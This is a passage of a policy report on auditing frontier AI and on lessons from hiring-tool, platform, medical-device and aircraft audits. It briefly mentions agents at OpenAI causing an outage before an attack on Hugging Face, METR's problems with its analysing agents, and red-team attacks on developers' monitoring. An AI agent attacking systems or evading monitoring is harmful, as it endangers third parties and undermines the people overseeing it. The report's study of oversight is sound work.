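In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the Hugging Face investigation.

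OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust" after an internal investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denies that safety concerns or speaking out played any part in the dismissals. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details publicly.

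The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak says the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three say in a letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. The three also fear that how OpenAI has talked about the dismissals will discourage colleagues from raising concerns.

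The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't disclose without revealing the same sensitive information, or it may have punished people for being too open with an outsider. Either way, employees meeting an auditor now have a reason to say less. Developers and auditors could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before the first interview, on what staff may discuss and who decides in doubtful cases. A law could also protect employees who answer an auditor's questions truthfully, even if an answer contains a trade secret, as long as the auditor must keep it confidential.

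### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. If an auditor copies a model's parameters onto a poorly protected computer, thieves can steal in an afternoon what cost billions of dollars to make. Attackers already target auditors, and METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an auditor holding the parameters of six frontier models would attract much more determined attackers.

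These are mainly reasons to control where and how auditors see material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. METR's trouble with its analysing agents is a reason to be cautious about such summaries, particularly if the developer's own model writes them.

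The two audits in the FRONTIER Act bill would need different kinds of access. A compliance auditor checking how long Birch's biologists worked can read dated logs at Birch's offices and leave without copies, and she rarely needs the model's parameters. An IVO assessing whether Birch's safeguards are adequate has to attack them, and may need to retrain the model or test a version without safeguards. It could do this on Birch's computers, but it would need some assurance that Birch wasn't watching its tests and preparing the next version to pass them.

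The bill's maximum penalty for withholding access is $1 million a day, more than a fifth of the daily revenue of a developer that barely qualifies as "very large".

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold material from the public than from an auditor. METR read over a thousand unredacted transcripts and published thirty quotations, which is a reasonable balance in principle. The weakness was that OpenAI made the final decisions on redactions. In a regulatory audit, the authority should settle disputes about what the public may read.

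### Auditors stationed inside developers

California legislators have proposed giving auditors continuous access. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, with Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas as co-author. The bill would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a reading of the bill's text, strongly endorses it but expects legislators to fix some technical problems.

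The events at OpenAI show what a resident auditor might add. On 4 July agents caused an outage in an internal software store, and the next day OpenAI began a security investigation. It paused some evaluations, replaced the store and approved new experiments on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. METR's team arrived on 29 July and could only reconstruct events. An auditor already on site could have asked on 6 July why OpenAI thought it was safe to restart. But she might not have asked the right question, since OpenAI's own security staff had looked into the outage and the attack still happened.

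A resident auditor couldn't follow tens of thousands of agents just by being on site. She would also need automated monitoring and the right to see its alerts. Brundage and colleagues would combine such monitoring with periodic deep audits and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, which seems a better use of experts than having them watch screens. Resident auditors may also grow too close to the people they work beside, a familiar worry about bank examiners.

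AB 1 is only a bill, and Congress could block it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with California's proposals if Congress adopted it as written. The FRONTIER Act, which would override state audit rules, would be another obstacle if its sponsors reintroduce it.

### Are there enough auditors?

There are almost certainly not yet enough auditors for adequacy assessments and deep technical audits. METR's own list for 2026 has eight reviews and tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems, in addition to the Hugging Face investigation. That is a lot for one nonprofit, but it covers only two companies, and six have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December. In two of METR's projects, one or two people spent three weeks attacking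 a developer's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities, so even small teams are useful if their members are skilled enough.

A shortage of qualified people is probably a tighter constraint than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it takes longer to find people who understand frontier models, can keep secrets and don't work for a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations with different skills form consortia, and that the field set up an accreditation programme with specialist qualifications. Compliance audits should be easier to staff, because an experienced auditor from another industry can learn to check whether Birch ran a test when it said it did.

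AI could do some of the work, as it did for METR, but adding more AI auditors helps less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that copies of similar models tend to miss the same faults. If *n* auditors' mistakes have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A hundred AI auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth slightly less than two independent ones. If they also share a blind spot with the model they are auditing, no number of them will find the problems in that blind spot. Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this, since Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

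Using another company's model also creates a practical problem, because Birch won't want to send its confidential logs to a competitor. An auditor could avoid this by running a downloadable model on a secure computer at Birch's offices. She should still have people recheck the findings her conclusion depends on, and people who can do that are in short supply.

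## What the first mandatory AI audits produced

Illinois's auditors won't start work until 2028, but auditors elsewhere have produced several years of reports under two other laws. New York City has enforced a requirement for yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, but few employers there have published one. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, including the algorithms that choose what users see. The first reports came out in late 2024. Nearly all the platforms have published an audit, and nearly all their reports are negative.

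### New York's law on hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer or employment agency to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. Its rules define such a tool narrowly. The tool must use machine learning or a similar technique, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which means the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's opinion.

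Suppose a New York employer screens applicants with CV-ranking software bought from a vendor. If the ranking counts for 40 per cent of the decision and no other factor counts for more than 30, the employer needs an audit. If it gives the ranking and a recruiter's opinion equal weight, it doesn't need one, even if it turns away just as many people. The employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

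Hazel is responsible for the audit even if Cedar arranges it. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit she can't work for either company or have a direct or material financial interest in either one. The city doesn't approve auditors, so nobody checks these conditions in advance.

Hazel must post a summary in the jobs section of its website, with the audit date, the data source, the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

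### A ratio of 0.625

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Suppose Cedar's software puts 80 of 200 white applicants and 30 of 120 Black applicants through to an interview. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 25 per cent. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

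25% / 40% = 0.625

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Hazel's ratio of 0.625 is well below that, and Hazel must publish it. But Local Law 144 doesn't require Hazel to repair the software, stop using it or explain the gap. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected applicant could cite the published ratio in a lawsuit.

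An employer covered by New York City's Local Law 144 has a financial reason to hide a bad audit. The maximum fine for not publishing the results is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers under the law, points out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

The ratio is also less certain than it appears, because many applicants don't state their race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much these applicants could change it. Suppose another 60 of Hazel's applicants left the question blank. If all 60 were Black and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 30 out of 180, and the ratio would fall to 0.42. If the software selected them all instead, the rate would be 90 out of 180 and the ratio would be 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues accept that neither extreme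 is likely, but readers can't tell from the published 0.625 how wide the range is.

For tools that give scores, the rules compare how often each group scores above the median. This comparison can miss discrimination entirely. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two rates is a perfect 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 men and 4 women, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, but the audit doesn't show this disparity.

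### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it doesn't represent employers of warehouse staff, for example.

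The study can't show how many of the 95 per cent of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer in this group might not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope, as Hazel could. It may be waiting for an auditor, have put the report where a student wouldn't find it, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. An outsider can't distinguish these cases, a condition that the study calls "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, an effect of the law that isn't included in the count of audits.

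Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and included reports posted by software vendors. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53 per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. These findings can be reconciled because one audit can contain twenty ratios and counts toward the 53 per cent if even one is below 0.8. Both sets probably make the tools look better than they are, since several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

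The published audits were often poor. In 83 per cent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. About 16 per cent of reports used artificial "test data", which the rules allow when real data are too scarce. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores don't systematically favour any group, so those audits provide no information about the tool. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed one.

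### What auditors told researchers

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of whom offered audits or related services. Several said audits were hard to carry out because the vendor usually holds the data, but the law puts duties only on the employer. Confidentiality agreements between the two sometimes blocked the auditor's access entirely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* attributes these problems to the rules, which leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

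One auditor said the guidance on sampling was so thin that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave excellent results. The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said people still inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed half its applicants were women.

Auditors also disagreed about independence. Some sold advice to the companies they audited, while others thought this disqualified an auditor. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent, although this is a first-party audit.

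The definition of a covered tool is narrow partly because vendors and employers lobbied for a narrow one. Civil-society groups asked the city to delete the words "substantially assist", predicting that employers would use them to escape the law, but the words stayed in. More encouragingly, one auditor said in an interview that clients had started to document their AI systems and discuss how to use them responsibly.

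### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also found that 75 per cent of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

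The 32 companies were already known to have published an audit, so the review provides little evidence about employers that published nothing. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.) The department declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on them, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because a department that relies on complaints and receives few would be unlikely to see such evidence.

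*Null Compliance* attributes some of this passivity to the law, which it says gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department can act without a complaint. The Comptroller seems right about published audits, since officials need no special power to read a company's website. It would be harder for them to find out how much weight Hazel gives to a ranking.

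The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since required a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. In August 2026, a legal overview by Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the Comptroller's report as the main development under Local Law 144. The department can be forceful. The City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Secures $9.3 Million for Workers* describes a $5 million settlement with three delivery companies. The department would need to be somewhat more forceful in regulating hiring software.

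### How the European audits work

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks, shops and search engines. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, including hiring and paying an independent auditor to audit them at least once a year under Article 37.

Much of what the auditor checks has little to do with AI, such as whether a platform publishes clear terms. But some duties concern *recommender systems*, the algorithms that select and order what each user sees. A platform must offer at least one version of its feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. It must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" from its service and algorithms, including harm to children and elections.

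The auditor must reach a reasonable level of assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes. The Commission set out the method in a separate "delegated" regulation. The draft that *Addressing the regulatory gap* examined told auditors to consider three kinds of risk. For a feed without profiling, they are roughly these:

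- *Inherent risk:* the feed is complicated and could easily go on using people's viewing history.
- *Control risk:* the platform's own checks would miss the mistake.
- *Detection risk:* the auditor's tests would miss it too.

If the inherent and control risks are high, the auditor has to test more to bring the detection risk down.

Article 37, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to say what it will do, and must justify any recommendation it rejects. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion may decline to give an opinion (a *disclaimer of opinion*) but must explain why.

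Small specialist firms conducted most New York audits, whereas large accountancy firms are prominent in Europe. EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). The European reports are also much fuller. The report that X (2025) published on its second audit runs to 86 pages and describes the auditor's tests and their results.

### What the European auditors concluded

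In the first round, 18 of 19 services, all except Wikipedia, received negative reports, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. In the second round, a year later, at least 19 of 23 services received negative reports, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

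These counts may make the platforms look worse than they are, because a platform can meet dozens of duties and still get a negative report for failing one. The most common failure in the second round was on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to tell someone who reported illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. According to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, 43 per cent of reports gave a negative opinion on this duty. The failure matters to the people who report content, but it is not what most worries people about recommender algorithms.

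The results on systemic risk were much more favorable. Most first-round opinions were positive, sometimes with comments, and only X received a negative one, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The auditors mainly checked whether a platform had a documented process and whether its list of risks matched its list of remedies. Suppose a video platform writes that its feed could show teenagers videos promoting eating disorders, and that a filter reduces this risk. An auditor can confirm that the document exists and the filter is running without learning whether teenagers now see fewer such videos. These checks amount to a compliance audit, but the DSA requires remedies to be effective, so an adequacy assessment is also needed.

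DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that platforms defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. A platform that sets itself an easy target is like Larch with its limit on wrongful alerts. Some reports do at least include the benchmarks, so critics can dispute them.

The audits seem to have had a modest effect on the platforms. KPMG found that terms and conditions, the handling of users' reports and transparency reporting were still common problems in the second round, but Snapchat's result improved from "negative" to "positive with comments". KPMG audits platforms itself, so its benchmark is more useful for counting results like these than for judging the auditors' work.

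### Where auditors declined to conclude

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for four services, all of which the Commission was investigating for possible breaches of their systemic-risk duties. In its benchmark of the round, KPMG counted two reports with no overall opinion. It also found that auditors declined to reach a conclusion on certain duties at every platform with an open investigation.

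Auditors had an understandable reason to be cautious about matters the Commission was investigating, because it might soon contradict them with better evidence. But the Commission opens investigations where it already has doubts, so auditors gave no opinion on the platforms and duties where officials most needed a second view.

It also makes it hard to tell whether official decisions agree with the audits. By KPMG's second-round count, the Commission had opened 15 investigations and finished three, two of which ended in binding commitments and one in a fine. The fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, the platform's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the auditor's negative opinion on systemic risk. Three decisions are too few to establish a track record. In Gujarat, by comparison,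 researchers could measure how often auditors were wrong because someone rechecked the same chimneys.

### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first chatbot to be designated. OpenAI must comply with the extra duties that designation brings by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The first platforms, designated in April 2023, had until 28 November 2024 to publish an audit report. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first report would be due in spring 2028.

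It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million EU users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. If a teenager asks about dieting and ChatGPT looks up web pages, the audit clearly covers the answer. If ChatGPT answers from its training alone, OpenAI could argue that no search took place. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission starts supervising.

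### Faults of drafting and faults of enforcement

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A set calculation with no pass mark | All the Act's due-diligence duties, with some benchmarks set by the platform |
| Access | No right to the vendor's data | A right to relevant data, premises and answers to questions |
| Independence | No job with, or significant financial interest in, the employer or vendor during the audit | No related consulting for 12 months before or after, no fee that depends on the result, and a ten-year limit |
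| Who chooses the auditor | The employer or vendor | The platform |
| After a bad result | Publication only | A written response within a month; the Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act |

Better enforcement would have dealt with much of what the Comptroller found. A perfectly diligent official in New York would answer every complaint, read every published audit and fine employers whose summaries leave out required figures. But under Local Law 144 she couldn't order Hazel to do anything about a ratio of 0.625 or make Cedar hand over its data. She would also struggle to disprove Hazel's claim that a recruiter's opinion counts as much as the ranking. These problems come from how the law was drafted, and they are more serious than the enforcement failures. The city doesn't rely on the ratio for any decision, so the audits barely qualify as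 regulatory audits.

The city could fix the scope problem fairly easily by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement saying whether the law applies and why. It would then be clear whether an employer with no audit was claiming to be exempt, and officials could pursue false statements as violations. Illinois avoids most of this problem because it uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers need an audit. Gerchick and colleagues also want a public archive of all audits, partly because some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

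The European Commission can demand documents, inspect premises and impose large fines. It could finish investigations sooner and publish examples of what counts as an effective remedy for a systemic risk. Slow investigations and thin guidance are therefore mostly enforcement problems.

The rules on audit opinions have two drafting problems. One late notice to a user can produce a "negative" report, as can a dozen serious failures, so readers learn very little from the overall opinion. The rules also let auditors decline to reach a conclusion, and don't make clear that an open investigation isn't a sufficient reason to do so. The Commission could amend its delegated regulation to require auditors who decline for this reason to report their tests and the results, even if they leave the legal conclusion to the Commission.

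## Lessons from product safety

AI audits have a short record, but outsiders have checked medical devices and aircraft for decades, and courts and official investigators have studied some of the failures closely. In the EU, private notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays them. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices with its own staff. Employees of US aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

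### Industrial silicone with a CE mark

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women in 65 countries are believed to have received faulty implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors noticed that unusually many implants were rupturing.

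As PIP's notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design file and audited its quality system. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union records eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. PIP therefore had time to hide the drums of industrial gel.

PIP, a French breast implant maker, could not easily hide a mismatch between the approved gel it bought and the implants it made. A factory that puts 300 grams of gel into each of 50,000 implants a year needs 15 tonnes, so if it bought only two tonnes of approved gel, the other 13 came from somewhere else. The auditors had looked at PIP's purchase orders. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), relied on findings that from 2002 PIP bought too little approved gel for the implants it made, and that it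 bought none in 2004.

TÜV Rheinland argued that, to spot the gap, an auditor would have had to separate the approved gel from seven others that PIP bought from the same supplier, match it to the right implants and allow for old stock. That would have taken work, but a whole year without any purchases should have prompted the auditor to ask why.

The auditors had other warnings, including repeated problems with PIP's sterilisation and complaint handling. The Cour de cassation accepted findings that the auditors had played down these problems and recommended keeping the certificate. TÜV Rheinland's French sister company, which supplied auditors, had also grown steadily closer to PIP and set the notified body's fee. The audit firm Rowan faced the same temptation with Birch.

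Incident reports apparently gave little warning. TÜV Rheinland told the court that PIP's reported rupture rate was about 0.04 per cent from 2002 to 2007, similar to other manufacturers' rates, and that officials saw a rise only in late 2009. The company had an interest in saying so, but the figures came from a report by French health authorities. If the figures are right, relying only on incident data would not have exposed the fraud any earlier than the authorities did.

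### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

The EU court held that the directive then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps needed to find out whether it did. *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court's press release, adds that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law decides whether those people can claim damages.

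National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim in June 2017. The German case proceeded on the assumption that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records, so nobody could argue that it had missed a warning in them.

In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to find it liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the award was €3,000 for each of more than 13,000 women.

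In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld a Paris court's finding that TÜV Rheinland was liable from September 2006, when the warnings already justified an unannounced visit. It also faulted the Paris judges for not dating the liability from earlier, given the missing gel purchases of 2004. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the court set aside all or part of three appeal courts' rulings that day and sent the case to Lyon. The company stresses that criminal courts found it was a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test products. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 rulings that again accept that a certifier can be liable for not making inspections that could have exposed the defect.

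In another case, 13 women won a modest average of €16,555 each in early 2023, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). This was almost 13 years after the fraud came to light. The possibility of a lawsuit may make auditors more careful, but it can't replace checks that catch a fault early.

### Stricter rules and too few auditors

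The European Commission responded in 2013 by recommending unannounced audits. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made them compulsory at least once every five years and required notified bodies to test samples of the product. For the riskiest devices, the auditor must also compare the amount of material bought with the number of devices made, where appropriate. A lead auditor must generally leave a client after three years.

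The 2017 regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. Experts from the Commission and other countries now join the national authority in assessing each applicant. This was a sensible response to uneven standards, but only about 20 organisations had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. Certification typically took 13 to 18 months.

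The EU avoided a shortage of medical devices by extending older certificates. The transition will now end in 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic tests, but says manufacturers still can't predict how long certification will take.

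Nobody has measured how many frauds the new audits prevented. The drawbacks are much easier to see, because manufacturers can count late certificates and withdrawn products. This helps explain why the Commission now wants to loosen the rules. The change is expected to save €3.3 billion a year, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication.

Under the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to amend its medical device regulations, notified bodies would make unannounced audits only "for cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Arthur Cox's *MDR/IVDR Overview of the Commission's December 2025 Proposed Amendments* says that remote audits could replace visits, and that notified bodies would review the technical files of some devices only when concerns arise. Most certificates would no longer expire after five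 years, according to a UK government memorandum, though periodic reviews would continue.

Two associations with money at stake disagree about the reform of EU medical device rules. TÜV-Verband, whose members include TÜV Rheinland, warned on 3 December 2026 that fewer independent checks could endanger patients. That day, the European Parliament's health committee approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, argues that the reform keeps the core of oversight and directs auditors to the products and companies that pose the most risk.

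TÜV-Verband has the better argument on unannounced audits. Limiting them to "for cause" is close to the duty the EU court found in the old directive, and PIP deceived its auditors for years under that duty. An auditor who needs a reason to turn up unannounced may never find one, because the company has tidied up before each announced visit. Dropping routine reviews of low-risk products looks much safer.

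For AI, the equivalent of the gel calculation is an account of computing power. Suppose Birch's data centres provided 100 million chip-hours last year, and its records of training, testing and customer use add up to 82 million. An auditor should ask what the other 18 million were used for. This could expose a large model that Birch trained in secret, but it would miss a small one. It would also miss retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which might take 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.005 per cent of the total, too little to distinguish from rounding errors.

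The shortage of auditors is even more directly relevant to AI. The EU had around 20 notified bodies for medical devices when its new rules began and still had to postpone deadlines. Frontier AI has fewer qualified auditors than that, though it also has far fewer companies to audit. Faveri and Auld (2023) examined audits of biofuels, food safety and data privacy in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, and concluded that lawmakers shouldn't assume that competent AI auditors exist. A legislature could license auditors first and require audits once enough auditors are ready, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors propose for the largest developers.

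### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises selected Boeing employees to decide on its behalf whether many parts and systems meet its rules. Boeing still pays these employees and decides whether to promote them. When the 737 MAX was in development, about 1,500 people had this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had just over 40 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans.

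In both 737 MAX crashes, control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in 2016. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training didn't.

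A US House of Representatives committee described an earlier missed warning in its final report of September 2020. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react in about four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency, and no rule required them to. Of the authorised employees who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent said they perceived undue pressure.

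Official investigators disagreed about whether delegation was to blame. The House committee thought the FAA had delegated too much, to people with a conflict of interest. A committee that advised the Transportation Secretary defended the delegation system in January 2020. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries took a middle position in October 2019. It found that extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the FAA stays involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work. The panel's view fits the evidence best, because an official can't decide which work to keep rather than delegate if the company hasn't told her that a system has become four times as powerful.

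### A one-in-a-billion threshold

Aviation has a numerical safety target that AI lacks. A failure that would be catastrophic should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No one can show this by flying, since by the rule of three (the bound of 3/*n* after *n* clean tests) it would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers calculate it from parts instead. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is

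1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

Two independent sensors would beat the target by a factor of ten, while one sensor alone misses it by a factor of 10,000. Boeing could rely on a single sensor for MCAS because it had classified a false activation as less than catastrophic. That classification depended on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The target was precise, but Boeing never applied it to MCAS because it had misjudged how pilots would respond.

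An AI developer might multiply failure rates in the same way. If a model refuses 99 per cent of requests for weapons instructions, and a separate filter stops 99 per cent of the answers the model does give, one request in 10,000 should succeed. But if the requests that get past the model are disguised in a way that also gets their answers past the filter, one in 100 succeeds. Sensors usually fail by accident, whereas attackers look for a trick that defeats every safeguard at once. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that the safeguards fail independently before accepting the one-in-10,000 figure.

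### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Among other changes:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees whom a manufacturer selects to act for it.
- These employees can speak to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work face fines.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.
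- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates decisions on that feature.

In February 2024, an expert panel that the Act created found that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against the authorised employees, but that managers could still do so by influencing pay and the order of layoffs. This is useful evidence about one part of the reform, but it is too early to know whether certification has become safer, because manufacturers design few new airliners and each stays in service for decades.

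In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The fault was in production and not in the certified design, so the accident doesn't settle the question either, but it did expose weak FAA oversight of Boeing's factories. In September 2025, the FAA nonetheless began letting Boeing issue some final safety certificates for individual aircraft again, after years of issuing all of them itself.

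AI legislators could copy the protected channel for reporting to the regulator almost unchanged. Every company that signed the White House accord will have an internal team that checks its controls. If Birch's biologists could report a shortened test to an official without a manager's permission, and the manager risked a fine for punishing them, the official might learn of it before the release. The duty to disclose critical systems would be harder to copy, because Boeing's engineers designed MCAS and knew what it was for, while a language model can acquire a dangerous skill in training that nobody intended or noticed. Birch can disclose only what it has found, so the duty would have to cover test results and changes in testing as well as design.

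### Public reviewers at the FDA

A manufacturer pays the FDA a fee to review a medical device, but it can't choose the reviewer or take its business elsewhere. This removes the main commercial reason for leniency, though it doesn't ensure that the reviewer asks for enough evidence.

Most devices that need a review reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used it for the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal moves against metal. The FDA cleared the hip without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. British data suggested that roughly one in eight patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

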